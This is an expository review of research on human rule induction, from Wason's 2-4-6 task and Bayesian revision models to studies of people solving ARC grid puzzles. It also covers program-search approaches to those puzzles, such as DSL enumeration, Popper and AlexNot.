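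People can't know which row they are in, but they may know how common the thing they are looking for is. Suppose tornadoes occur on 100 of 1,000 stormy days, and a forecaster's rule also picks out 100 days, 60 of them correctly. The rule then wrongly includes 40 days and misses 40 tornadoes. A positive test, which checks a day the rule picked, has a 40 in 100 chance of finding a mistake. A negative test has a chance of 40 in 900, or about 4%. If the guess and the true rule each cover a share p of all cases and aren't identical, then

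P(refuted by a positive test) / P(refuted by a negative test) = (1 − p) / p

Positive tests therefore reveal mistakes more often than negative tests whenever p is below one half. Klayman and Ha argue that it usually is, because people mostly try to explain uncommon things.

The formula assumes that the guess covers about as many cases as the true rule. The true rule in Wason's task is also fairly uncommon, since about one in six triples drawn from a large range are increasing, but "up in twos" covers only a tiny fraction of these. People had trouble because the starting example led them to guess rules much narrower than the true one.

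Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues that supports their reading. The researchers kept Wason's rule but told participants that every triple was either a "DAX" or a "MED". Increasing triples were DAX and all the others were MED. Participants did much better than usual, even though they used fewer negative tests. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover, so a positive test of a guess about MED could reveal a mistake about DAX.

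*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* argues that students can solve the 2-4-6 task without trying to disconfirm their guess. A student can suppose that a different rule holds and look for a triple that fits it. Someone who tries 2, 4, 7 may be trying to refute "up in twos" or hoping to confirm "increasing". The triple and the answer are the same in both cases, so a list of tests is weak evidence about motives.

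Klayman and Ha explain why positive testing is a sensible habit, but their argument doesn't fully justify what Wason's students did. After students announced a wrong rule and Wason rejected it, more than half of the triples they tried next still fitted that rule. Some of these students may have been checking another property, such as order. Others seem to have been unable to come up with a better guess to test.

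### What happens to a guess after an error

An older account of how people replace a failed guess is "win-stay, lose-shift", in which the learner keeps a guess while it works and switches to another when it fails. In the experiments behind this idea, people might see letters that were X or T, large or small, black or white, and on the left or right, and had to learn which of these eight features made a choice correct. How a learner finds the next guess matters a great deal in a grid puzzle, but hardly at all with so few candidates.

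In 2014 the psychologist Elizabeth Bonawitz and her colleagues proposed a method called "win-stay, lose-sample". The learner starts with one rule, drawn at random in proportion to its prior probability. If the next example fits, the learner keeps the rule. If not, the learner draws a new one in proportion to its posterior probability given all the examples so far. In one version for noisy evidence, the learner keeps the rule with a probability equal to the likelihood of the new observation under that rule.

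Each learner has only one rule in mind, but a large group of them reproduces the Bayesian answer. Suppose that before a new example d, the share of learners holding each rule h equals its posterior P(h | E), and that the rules which fit d have a total probability of S. Learners holding those rules keep them, and the other 1 − S draw again. For any rule that fits d, P(h | E) = S × P(h | E, d), so the new share is

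S × P(h | E, d) + (1 − S) × P(h | E, d) = P(h | E, d)

The invented lengths for b230c067 illustrate this. After two demonstrations, 92.8% of learners hold "rightmost" and 5.8% hold "least common". The third demonstration makes those who hold "rightmost" draw again, and four in five of them draw "least common". That adds 74.2 percentage points to the 5.8, for a total of 80%, which is the share that Bayes' rule gives.

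Bonawitz and her colleagues tested the win-stay method on adults and preschool children by giving them problems about cause and effect and asking them to guess again after each piece of evidence. Averaged answers can't distinguish this method from one in which people draw a fresh guess every time, because both give the Bayesian proportions. The sequence of one person's guesses can distinguish them, because a win-stay learner changes guesses less often. The guesses of both age groups were consistent with the win-stay method.

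The method saves a learner from keeping every rule in mind, but only until the first error. The learner then has to draw a rule from the posterior distribution over all the rules, and the proposal doesn't explain how a person could do that when there are infinitely many possible rules.

**Keeping the rule and remembering exceptions.** A learner can also keep a rule that sometimes fails instead of searching for a new one. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, propose that people sort objects by forming simple logical rules and memorising the occasional exception. Their model, RULEX, first looks for a single-feature rule that makes no mistakes. If it finds none, it accepts one that works well enough, and if that fails too, it tries combinations of features. It then stores some of the objects that the rule gets wrong, often recording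 only some of their features. When a new object arrives, RULEX checks the stored exceptions before applying the rule. Chance affects which features it tries and what it stores, so the model predicts that different people will end up with different rules and exceptions.

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins ran a well-known experiment whose results the model has to explain. They had people learn to sort eight objects, which varied in shape, colour and size, into two groups of four, and compared six ways of dividing the objects.

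| Type | What separates the groups | Best single-feature rule |
|---|---|---|
| I | One feature | 8 of 8 right |
| II | A combination of two features, such as black triangles and white squares against the rest | 4 of 8 |
| III, IV and V | One feature, with one exception in each group | 6 of 8 |
| VI | All three features, with no simpler pattern | 4 of 8 |

People learned Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III to V at about the same speed, and Type VI last. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) repeated the study in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* and found the same order. Surprisingly, people found Type II easier than the types in which one feature is enough to classify six objects correctly, even though no single feature helps with Type II. This is probably because they could ignore the third feature completely once they had the two-feature rule, whereas exceptions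 force a learner to look at more features.

These results don't prove that people use rules, because a model without rules can also explain them. An exemplar model stores the examples and sorts a new object by its similarity to them, giving more weight to the features that matter. Nosofsky and Johansen report that such a model also accounts very well for the 1961 results. In *Evaluating categorization and connectionistic models of conceptual rule learning*, Choi compared RULEX with an exemplar model called ALCOVE, using detailed data from people who had been told which features mattered. ALCOVE fitted their learning better. How quickly people learn to sort a few objects is therefore a poor guide to whether they have a rule in mind. Researchers learn more when they also ask people to state their guesses.

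Neil Bramley and his colleagues used computer versions of Zendo, a game in which players test arrangements against a secret rule, to study how people form guesses. Players wrote down their guesses, which could combine ideas freely, as in "there is a red piece and nothing is bigger than it". In work published in 2018, the group compared two ways of generating such guesses. One assembled rules at random from a grammar and then checked them against the evidence. The other started with an arrangement that fit the secret rule, picked out something true of it and built a rule from that. The second method matched people's guesses better.

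Jan-Philipp Fränken, Nikos Theodoropoulos and Bramley (2022) then studied how people revise their guesses in *Algorithms of adaptation in inductive inference*. Participants ran small experiments, guessed a hidden rule, received more evidence and guessed again. The second guesses kept quirks of the first. The researchers compared several models and found that the best one made small changes to a person's earlier guess. This kind of model treats the rule as a phrase with replaceable parts. It swaps one part, compares the new version with the old for simplicity and fit to the evidence, and usually keeps the better one. It repeats these steps a few times.

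Editing the current guess makes the search much smaller. If a rule has four parts with ten options each, there are 10,000 possible rules, but only 36 differ from the current guess in exactly one part. However, a learner who edits may never reach a good rule several changes away, especially if the steps in between fit the evidence no better. The final guess also depends on the first one. Under win-stay, lose-sample, two people whose different guesses have just failed would draw replacements from the same distribution, so their new guesses shouldn't resemble their old ones. In the 2022 study, people's revised guesses kept quirks of their earlier ones, which counts against that prediction.

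Editing a guess doesn't guarantee a simple answer. Bramley and Fei Xu (2023) had 54 children, aged about nine on average, and 50 adults play a similar game. The children ran more elaborate tests than the adults and proposed more varied and much more complicated rules, but they found the simple explanation less reliably. Bramley and Xu attribute this to the children's less finely tuned way of constructing guesses.

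The three accounts predict different behaviour when the third demonstration of b230c067 refutes "rightmost". A learner who draws a new rule would usually get "least common" with the invented lengths. A learner who edits the rule would replace only "rightmost". A learner who stores exceptions would remember the third grid as one and still use "rightmost" on the test input. This last prediction extends RULEX, which models sorting, to grid puzzles. It suggests a second explanation for the most common wrong answer, which is that some people may have noticed the counterexample and set it aside.

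### When the examples are given

Psychologists call a task a selection task if the learner chooses the examples and a reception task if the experimenter does. The 2-4-6 task and Zendo are selection tasks. A grid puzzle is a reception task in which all the demonstrations stay in view.

Conservative focusing and positive testing describe how people choose new examples, so neither applies directly to a puzzle with fixed demonstrations. The solver still chooses which demonstrations to check a guess against and how carefully. The 2-4-6 experiment didn't measure that choice because its students wrote their own examples.

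The trap in the 2-4-6 task takes a different form in grid puzzles. "Up in twos" fails in the 2-4-6 task because it covers only some of the triples that fit the true rule. A complete rule for a grid puzzle gives exactly one output for every input, so a rule that differs from the true one must give a wrong output for some input. A demonstration with that input would refute the rule, but the designer may not have included one. An incomplete guess can be true of every demonstration and still not solve the puzzle. In b230c067, a solver could confirm three times that "one shape turns red and the others blue" without learning which shape to turn red.

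Findings about revision are more likely to apply to reception tasks, in which people are given the examples. In one of the 2022 experiments, participants received new evidence that someone else had gathered, and their revised guesses still kept parts of the earlier ones. The preference for simple "and" rules also appears in reception tasks. McGlynn cites a 1960 experiment by Earl Hunt and Carl Hovland in which "and", "or" and relational rules all fitted the examples. People offered "or" rules less often than the other two, which in Bayesian terms means they gave "or" rules a lower prior.

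Bruner and his colleagues also described two strategies for reception tasks. A "wholist" takes the first example that fits the concept, starts with all its features, and drops any that a later fitting example lacks. A "partist" starts with a guess based on a few features and, if it fails, has to find another that takes earlier examples into account. For b230c067, a wholist might note that the red shape in the first demonstration is the rightmost, the nearest to the top right and the least common. After the third demonstration, only "least common" would remain.

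The wholist avoids committing to "rightmost" but has to notice "least common" at the start. Bruner's cards made it easy to notice every feature, because each card had four attributes and the experimenter named them in advance. A shape in a grid has a position, a size, a colour and any number of relations to the other shapes, and a solver who doesn't think to count the shapes will leave "least common" off the list.

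## How do people solve grid puzzles?

*An N=1 observational study on interpretability of Natural General Intelligence (NGI)*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a voice recording its author made while solving the ARC puzzle for 27 September 2025. The author noticed at a glance that in the puzzle's three demonstrations, the shapes in each input reappeared in the output, and that one multicoloured rectangle stood out. About a minute and a half into the recording, the author guessed that this rectangle was a key to how the other shapes should be filled in. The rectangle had two lines of cells. Each cell in one line gave the colour of a shape, and the cell beside it in the other line gave the colour to fill that shape with.

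The author worked out the details on the first demonstration and confirmed them on the other two. In all three, the line giving the shapes' own colours was nearest the edge of the grid, either at the top or on the left. But in the test input the key was at the bottom, which made its top line the inner one, so reading the shapes' colours from the top line and reading them from the outer line gave different answers. The author considered the two rules equally simple, chose the top line and submitted a wrong grid. Swapping the two lines gave the right answer. This took 4 minutes and 9 seconds, including at least 45 seconds taking screenshots.

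Checking more carefully could not have prevented the mistake, because both rules reproduced every demonstration. The solver had to rely on a prior or a guess about the designer, and the author later discussed both. The top line seemed natural to a programmer, since programmers usually number the rows of an image from the top. The outer line required more colouring in the test input, and a designer would probably want to give the solver some work to do.

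One recording shows that a person can solve a puzzle this way, but not how many people do. The author had solved ARC puzzles before, and talking aloud may have changed the process as well as slowing it down. The recording also doesn't show how the author matched the shapes. The author describes this step as unconscious, with no series of guesses to report, and credits it with a large part of the solution. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, had a similar difficulty when they recorded people thinking aloud during ARC-AGI-3 games. Some players expressed an insight with only an interjection, and they did not voice every change of mind.

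### How often people are right

Larger studies give a better picture of what is typical, though with less detail about each person's reasoning. Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and flexible*, tested people on 40 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 training set, with output grids no larger than 15 by 15. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, extended the work to all 800 public puzzles. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, wanted to follow each person over many puzzles, so they selected 75 training puzzles whose input and output grids are the same size. They called this set CogARC. An experimenter supervised one group over video calls, while a larger group worked online unsupervised.

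All three studies used Chollet's procedure of up to three attempts at each puzzle, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback.

| Study | People | Puzzles | Puzzles per person | Right within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 95 | 40 | 10 | 83.8% |
| LeGris and colleagues, training set | 783 | 400 | 5 (10 for the first 241 people) | 76.2% |
| LeGris and colleagues, evaluation set | 946 | 400 | 5 | 64.2% |
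| Ahn and colleagues, supervised | 40 | 75 | 75 | 89.5% |
| Ahn and colleagues, online | 220 | 75 | 58 on average | 80.1% |

The variation comes partly from the choice of puzzles and people. The online CogARC figure excludes 13 participants who solved ten or fewer puzzles. *What common error patterns can tell us about human problem solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported an average of 78.9% for all 233 participants.

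H-ARC is the best source for average human accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 because it covers all the public puzzles, but the average depends heavily on the set of puzzles and the number of attempts.

| H-ARC puzzles | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| Evaluation set | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |

About one in nine people on the training set and one in four on the evaluation set left before finishing. To see how much this could matter, LeGris and colleagues first assumed that they would have failed every puzzle they skipped, and then that they would have solved them all. The three-attempt average ranged from 73.3% to 77.2% on the training set and from 55.9% to 68.9% on the evaluation set.

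An average can also hide what people can do. All but ten of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person, although on average only ten to twelve people tried each one. Two in five people solved all the training puzzles they were given, while about one in twelve solved none. The researchers warn that their averages describe internet workers paid at a particular rate, and that better rewards or more time pressure might change them.

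People also take longer than some accounts suggest. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average time for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle at about 30 seconds. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, people took 36 seconds just to make their first move and a little over three minutes to finish. In H-ARC, attempts averaged 4 minutes 19 seconds on the training set and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the evaluation set.

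### What makes a puzzle hard

Ahn and colleagues measured the difficulty of each CogARC puzzle by averaging people's scores on it. A person scored 1, 2 or 3 for solving the puzzle on the first, second or third attempt, and 4 for failing all three. The table shows how each puzzle's average score correlated with other measurements in the online group. The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relationship.

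| Measurement | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|
| Time before the first edit | 0.69 |
| Complexity of the rule, as rated by the researchers | 0.61 |
| Number of edits needed to draw the answer | 0.12 |
| Size of the test grid | 0.05 |
| Number of colours | −0.05 |
| Unnecessary edits | −0.01 |

Only the first two correlations are statistically significant. People looked at hard puzzles for longer before they started drawing, and hard puzzles tended to have complex rules. Three raters scored complexity from 1 to 3, according to how many core knowledge notions a rule used and how much its parts depended on one another. One of the simpler rules draws a blue outline around grey cells. A more complex one turns a group of connected cells green if it has fewer than three cells of the same colour, so the solver has to find the groups, count their cells and apply a condition.

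Big grids were no harder than small ones. The researchers also measured how directly people drew, by dividing the number of edits they made by the minimum needed to reach the grid they submitted. This ratio was also unrelated to difficulty. The hard part therefore seems to be finding the rule rather than drawing the answer.

The complexity ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because a rater who struggled with a puzzle might have judged its rule more complex. But Johnson and colleagues also asked participants to describe each rule in writing, and puzzles with longer descriptions had lower accuracy (r = −0.50). Both findings would fit with people trying short rules first, or with people considering rules in no particular order but finding those with many parts harder to keep in mind.

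In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed H-ARC timings for 400 puzzles. People spent less time on easy puzzles and solved them more often, but among attempts at the same puzzle, successful ones lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. The difference was larger on the hardest puzzles. About half of the 27% difference disappeared once Wang allowed for the number of actions people took on the grid, so some of the extra time went on drawing. Failed attempts may have been shorter because some people gave up early. However, the timings did not identify participants, so careful people may also both work more slowly and solve more puzzles.

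**Practice made people faster but no more accurate.** Over the online CogARC session, which could last two hours, people started drawing progressively sooner. Their difficulty scores got slightly worse, by about 0.005 points per puzzle, or a little under 0.4 points over all 75. Each person saw the puzzles in a different random order, so a run of harder puzzles at the end can't explain the decline. It is unclear whether rushing caused it, because the people who sped up most did not reliably lose the most accuracy.

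People may have learned to use the drawing tools without getting better at finding rules. That would be consistent with Chollet's aim of making every puzzle unique. But tiredness could have hidden some improvement at finding rules. The LessWrong author credited much of their success to knowing how puzzles and code tend to work. If such knowledge helps, people probably need more than two hours to acquire it.

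### What people gain from a second attempt

Accuracy in the online CogARC group rose by 13.3% from the first attempt to the second and by another 4.0% on the third. The gains on the H-ARC training set were similar, at 12.7 and 3.6 percentage points. In H-ARC, 40.1% of first attempts were wrong. People corrected about a third of these errors on the second attempt but only about one in eight of the remaining errors on the third, probably because those who had failed twice were furthest from finding the rule.

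LeGris and colleagues take these gains as evidence that people can correct themselves and consider other solutions. But a correct second answer doesn't show that someone refined their first rule. Some people may have had the right rule all along and just corrected a misplaced click. This probably accounts for a small part of the gain, since LeGris and colleagues found in their 2026 study of H-ARC errors that only about 4.5% of the distinct wrong grids were larger grids with one or two wrong cells. Other people may have started again with a new idea, or had two rules in mind from the start, as the LessWrong author did.

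Being told "wrong" gives a solver very little information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average, and only when the solver thinks both answers equally likely. The LessWrong author had two equally plausible rules, so a single "wrong" was enough to show which was right. Usually a solver learns much less. Suppose the test input in b230c067 had five shapes, and a solver had wrongly coloured the rightmost one red. "Wrong" would rule out that shape and leave four others, and the solver would still not know to count shapes. A solver who knew only that one of the shapes turns red could pick another at random and be right a quarter of the time.

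A demonstration that contradicts a guess is much more useful than being told the guess is wrong, because it includes the right output. People can still see the demonstrations after a wrong answer, so being told they are wrong may help mostly because they look again and notice evidence they had missed, such as the third demonstration in b230c067. If so, a second attempt should help most when the first guess fitted only some of the demonstrations, and less when it fitted all of them, unless the solver already had another rule in mind.

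Some people submitted the same grid again for a puzzle after being told it was wrong. Among the first 340 people in H-ARC, these repeats made up about 8% of the incorrect second and third submissions. The researchers then changed the software to block them. Wason's students had similarly announced rejected rules again in different words.

The clearest sign of refinement comes from a CogARC puzzle in which the solver completes a pinwheel pattern by adding a red part. On their first attempt, people commonly attached the new part in the wrong place, drew its mirror image instead of rotating it, or drew it correctly in the wrong colour. In their 2024 report, Ahn and colleagues found that people who had only the colour wrong were more likely to solve the puzzle eventually. We would expect this if people refine their answers, since these people had only one part to change. Still, this is only one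 puzzle, and the people with the wrong colour may have understood the pattern better to begin with.

H-ARC's data allow a better test of whether people refine their rules. Participants described their rule in words after their first submission, before learning whether it was right. Those who were wrong wrote a second description after solving the puzzle or running out of attempts. If people do refine their rules, the second description should keep parts of the first more often than a fresh guess would.

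### Why people make the same mistakes

On the pinwheel puzzle, 71 people submitted one of the three common wrong grids on their first attempt, and only 54 submitted the right one. On another CogARC puzzle, 44% of people gave similar wrong answers. People are very unlikely to agree this often by chance, so they must have shared some idea about what the answer should look like.

People made these shared mistakes before being told they were wrong, so the mistakes are evidence about their priors, not about how they respond to errors. People can make the same mistake using different rules, such as "rightmost" and "top right" in b230c067, and some may have had no rule at all. In H-ARC, 7.0% of the wrong answers on the training set were copies of the test input, which anyone can produce with one click.

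LeGris and colleagues have since found short programs that reproduce about half of the H-ARC errors they studied. Each program gives a rule that could have produced the wrong answer, but doesn't show how the person reached it. The researchers don't settle whether people form a guess from only some of the demonstrations, or look at all of them and then check the guess against only some.

### What the drawing records can show

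H-ARC also recorded more than half a million individual actions, such as colouring a cell or resizing the grid. Johnson and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of data to study a puzzle in which people have to line up red and yellow shapes with a blue one. People took different routes to the answer, but many passed through the same few intermediate grids. People either drew one complete object at a time or copied the input and moved the objects into place. Their wrong answers usually had the right shapes and colours, lined up correctly in one direction. This suggests that people think of the grid as a set of objects, as Chollet intended.

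But people may do most of their guessing before they start drawing. In the CogARC puzzle about small groups of connected cells, most people went almost straight to the grid they submitted, whether it was right or wrong. A few cleared the grid halfway through and then drew the same wrong answer again. For those who went straight to their answer, the record shows them carrying out a rule but not the alternatives they had considered. In the pinwheel puzzle, people took longer and more varied routes. They may have been testing ideas on the grid, or they may have known what they wanted to draw and had trouble drawing it.

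Ahn and colleagues found that people's edits overlapped much more on easy puzzles than on hard ones (r = −0.83 between overlap and difficulty). They interpret this as greater agreement about strategy. However, two people who reach the same answer will have coloured many of the same cells, whatever strategies they used. More people reach the right answer on easy puzzles, so their edits would overlap more even without a shared strategy.

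Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *ARCTraj* that earlier records show what people edit but not how their strategy develops. They collected about 10,000 solution attempts with software that lets people select whole objects and then move, rotate or flip them. Excluding selections, 37.7% of actions in ARCTraj worked on objects, compared with 0.9% in H-ARC. The object actions make the records easier to interpret, but the tools also influence what people do. Someone who clicks "rotate" may have been thinking of a rotation, or may have found that the button saved time.

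The online version of CogARC put the demonstrations and the person's answer on separate screens and recorded each switch between them. A return to the demonstrations after a wrong answer suggests that the person was checking something. But all the demonstrations were on the same screen, so the record can't show which one the person looked at. To find out, researchers would need to track people's eyes or reveal one demonstration at a time.

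### Complete rules or partial ones

LeGris, Lake and Gureckis (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Model of Human Reasoning on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, suggest that human reasoning on these puzzles is more approximate than a search for an exact program, and that limited mental resources help to shape it. The account so far has assumed instead that people find a complete rule and then carry it out. The paper's model alternates between definite operations, like the steps of a program, and a neural network that fills in the rest from statistical patterns. The paper compares the model's answers with people's errors in H-ARC.

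In the pinwheel puzzle, a person working this way might have a definite rule for part of the answer, such as "add a red piece to the centre", and then draw a piece that looks right. They could easily draw the mirror image by mistake, because it has the right size and colour and makes the pattern look complete. Someone with a complete but mistaken rule, "reflect the piece", would draw the same grid.

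The evidence so far fits both views. Many people can describe a rule in words, which suggests that they have one. But in H-ARC and the 2021 study they wrote the description after drawing their answer, so some may have worked out the rule while explaining what they had drawn. The LessWrong author reports some of each, first matching shapes at a glance and then finding a definite rule about the key. Short programs can reproduce about half of the errors in H-ARC, but the other half could come from approximate drawing, more complicated rules or people who had stopped trying.

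A second test input could help separate the two views. A person with a complete but wrong rule should make the same kind of mistake on both inputs, and a researcher who worked out that rule from the first answer could predict every cell of the second. A person who was partly going by appearance would be harder to predict. H-ARC can't provide this test, because its participants saw only the first test input even when a puzzle had more than one.

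## How does a program search find the rule?

A program search generates candidate programs, runs them on the demonstrations and keeps the ones that reproduce every output. *ARC-AGI 2025* (2025), a review of research on the puzzles, describes the simplest version. A developer picks a programming language, and the computer tries programs in that language on the demonstration inputs, from shortest to longest. It stops at the first program that gets every output right and runs that program on the test input. If the language can express the intended rule, the search will eventually reach it, unless it stops at a shorter program that also fits.

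The difficulty is how long this takes. Most programs in a general language such as Python have nothing to do with grids, so developers usually search a DSL instead. ARC-DSL, a well-known one by Michael Hodel, has 160 operations. The table shows how many programs it would allow if every operation turned one grid into another, and how long a computer would take to test them, assuming a million per second.

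| Steps in the program | Number of programs | Time to test them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | Less than a millisecond |
| 2 | 25,600 | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 4,096,000 | 4 seconds |
| 4 | 655,360,000 | 11 minutes |

Trying every five-step program would take 29 hours, and trying every six-step program would take 194 days. Each extra step multiplies the work by 160, so a computer 160 times as fast could search programs only one step longer in the same time. Many useful operations also need a colour or a second grid, which adds to the choices.

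*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes PeARL, a DSL of about 70 operations. A program of five operations is enough for b230c067. For the "rightmost" rule, it can split the grid into shapes, pick the rightmost one, paint it red, paint a copy of the whole grid blue and lay the red shape on top. PeARL also has an operation that picks the one item unlike the others. Using that operation to pick the shape instead gives the intended rule, provided that only one shape is different and the operation ignores position. The two programs are the same length, so a shortest-first search in PeARL ranks them equally until it runs them on the third demonstration.

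### Making the search smaller

Types reduce the number of programs to test. A type is a label for the kind of thing an operation takes or returns, such as a grid, a colour or a list of grids. PeARL's operation for picking the rightmost shape takes a list of grids, and only seven of the operations return one. A search that uses types therefore has seven options at that point instead of about 70, and it skips invalid programs, such as one that rotates a colour.

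Many of the remaining programs do the same thing. PeARL has six operations that rotate or reflect a grid. They form 1,296 four-step sequences, which can produce at most eight different grids from any one input. A search can store the resulting grids, merge sequences that produce the same grids, and continue from each result only once. It has to compare results on the test input as well as the demonstrations. Otherwise it could merge two rules that agree on every demonstration but give different answers on the test input, like the LessWrong author's two ways of reading the colour key.

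A search can also reject a program before it is complete. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) describes a system called Neo that does this using known facts about each operation. For example, taking the first item of a list can't produce a number larger than the largest in the list. If the output needs a larger number and the remaining steps can't increase the result, Neo can discard every program that begins this way. A search on grid puzzles could use similar facts about colours, such as that rotating and cropping can't restore red cells once a partial program has erased them all.

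A neural network can learn which operations tend to suit which puzzles, so that the search tries likely programs first. DreamCoder trains such a network. It also extends its language by turning pieces of earlier solutions into new operations, so a program that once needed four steps may need only two. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted DreamCoder to ARC, and their version solved three times as many ARC puzzles as an earlier DreamCoder attempt.

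Using a neural network to guide the search helps only if it saves more time than it takes. If testing a program takes a microsecond and running the network takes ten milliseconds, the network has to save more than 10,000 tests per run. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, network-guided search still did not clearly beat brute force in late 2024 with a similar amount of computing.

*MADIL* (2025) uses description length, rather than a neural network, to decide which partial rules to develop. It found rules with up to 46 parts, whereas brute-force searches usually stop at three or four steps. But it solved only 59 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, while the brute-force program that won the first ARC competition solved 117. In one evaluation, its rules gave wrong test answers for 18% of the puzzles whose demonstrations they reproduced.

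### The program that won in 2020

Johan Sokrates Wind, who competes as Icecuber, wrote the winning program for the 2020 contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee report that it solved 20.6% of the hidden puzzles, though Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, put the figure at 19%. Entrants could submit three answers for each test input.

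Wind's DSL had 42 functions. Some came in several versions, such as one for each colour to erase, which made 142 in all. Each function took one grid and returned one grid, and the program applied up to four in a row, which allows about 407 million four-step sequences. The program applied each sequence to all the demonstration and test inputs together and stored the resulting set of grids, called a piece. It merged identical pieces and ended with at most about ten million. If a piece matched all the demonstration outputs, it already contained an answer for the test.

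The one-grid restriction kept the search manageable. With ten million pieces, a single operation that took two of them would have 100 trillion pairs to try. But many puzzles need two grids, such as b230c067, where a red shape goes on top of blue ones. Wind therefore combined grids only after the search had finished. If no piece matched the outputs exactly, the program layered several, repeatedly choosing one that best matched the cells not yet explained. It then ranked its candidates by complexity and submitted the best three.

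Other leading entries used similar searches. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, so different hand-made languages must have suited different puzzles. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) quotes Wind as writing, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI."

### Learning from a failed program

A plain search crosses one program off the list when it fails. Computer scientists have developed methods that learn more from each failure.

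In the 1970s, Tom Mitchell introduced the term "version space" for the set of all hypotheses, in a given language, that fit the examples so far. A computer that can order these hypotheses from specific to general can store only the most specific and the most general ones instead of listing them all. In the card experiment by Bruner and his colleagues, the participant has learned that three red circles with two borders fit the concept, that two red circles also fit, and that three green circles don't. The most specific concept left is "red circles with two borders" and the most general is "red". The version space also contains the two concepts between them, "red circles" and "red figures with two borders".

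No complete rule for a grid puzzle is more general than another, because each gives exactly one output for every input. But a condition inside a rule, such as the one that decides which shapes turn red, can be more general than another condition.

Counterexample-guided synthesis starts with a few examples and adds others only as needed. One part of the software proposes a program that fits the examples collected so far. Another part looks for a case that the program gets wrong and adds it to the collection. With the invented lengths for b230c067, a search that starts from the first demonstration proposes "rightmost", the shortest rule that fits. This rule also fits the second demonstration but not the third, so the search adds the third to the collection. The shortest rule that fits both collected demonstrations is "least common", which also fits the second. The search used the second demonstration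 only for checking, which saves little work with three demonstrations but a great deal with thousands of examples.

Engineers often have a full specification of what a program should do, so their software can search all possible inputs for counterexamples. In ARC, such software can search only the demonstrations, so it accepts a wrong rule if the rule fits all of them.

Cropper and Morel's system, named Popper after the philosopher, goes further by using a failed program to eliminate others. It learns logical rules from positive examples, which a rule should accept, and negative examples, which it should reject. If a rule accepts a negative example, it is too general, so Popper removes it and every more general rule. If a rule misses a positive example, it is too specific, so Popper removes it and every more specific rule. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) notes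 that these removals never eliminate a correct solution.

Cropper and Morel illustrate this with eight candidate programs for finding the last item in a list. Popper first tries "take the first item", which misses the positive examples, so it removes two programs that only add conditions to that one. It then tries "take the second item", which wrongly accepts *m* as the last letter of *emma*, so it removes two programs that include that rule as one of several alternatives. The third program it tries, "reverse the list and take the first item", works, so Popper tests only three of the eight.

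To use this method on b230c067, someone could run Popper to learn which shapes turn red, with the red shapes in the demonstration outputs as positive examples and the blue ones as negative examples.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Generate | "A shape turns red if it is rightmost" |
| Test | In the third demonstration, the rule accepts a blue shape and misses the red one |
| Constrain | Remove every rule of the form "rightmost or X", since it would still accept the blue shape, and every rule of the form "rightmost and X", since it would still miss the red one |

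If the language has 20 other properties, this one failure removes 40 two-part rules that Popper would otherwise have to test. On the next turn, Popper can generate "least common", which passes. The constraints don't remove the version of "rightmost" with an exception for the third demonstration, because it fits all the examples too. Popper returns the smallest program that fits, so it returns "least common" if that is shorter.

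This setup gives Popper a lot of help. Someone has already worked out that the grid consists of shapes, that nothing moves, and that only the choice of the red shape is in doubt. *Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024) applies similar methods to real ARC puzzles by giving the learner a few hand-written notions about objects. The paper tests the system on puzzles that need only those notions, so the results don't show how well it would do on the whole collection.

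### AlexNot

Popper treats a rule with one error as a failure, but such a rule may need only one change to be correct. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a program that can use partly successful rules. They built it without a neural network to see how far a search could get on ARC-AGI-2.

AlexNot searches for programs that compress a puzzle well. It scores each program on both its errors and its complexity, much as Rissanen's method does. With the invented figures for b230c067, "rightmost" scores only 2 bits worse than "least common", even though it makes an error.

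The search is evolutionary. It keeps a population of programs, makes altered copies of them (mutations) and favours the copies that score better. "Rightmost" could stay in the population after failing the third demonstration, and a mutation that replaced its shape-picking operation could then turn it into the intended rule. A search that kept only perfect programs would have to build the intended rule from scratch.

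Partial credit can also mislead a search. A program that paints every shape in b230c067 blue gets most of the cells right without choosing a shape. Keeping several different hypotheses makes a search less likely to get stuck on one like this. AlexNot produces a range of weighted answers that approximates a Bayesian posterior. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide its search towards promising programs.

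AlexNot scored 13.33% on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, equivalent to 16 of the 120 puzzles. It used 30 CPU-seconds per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. This is a respectable result for a search, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* lists making the puzzles "less brute-forcible" as a design goal. Case and Danger compare it with the top three private scores of 2025, which Vahdati and colleagues give as 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%, and estimate that AlexNot was over 5,000 times cheaper. However, those teams were tested on hidden puzzles.

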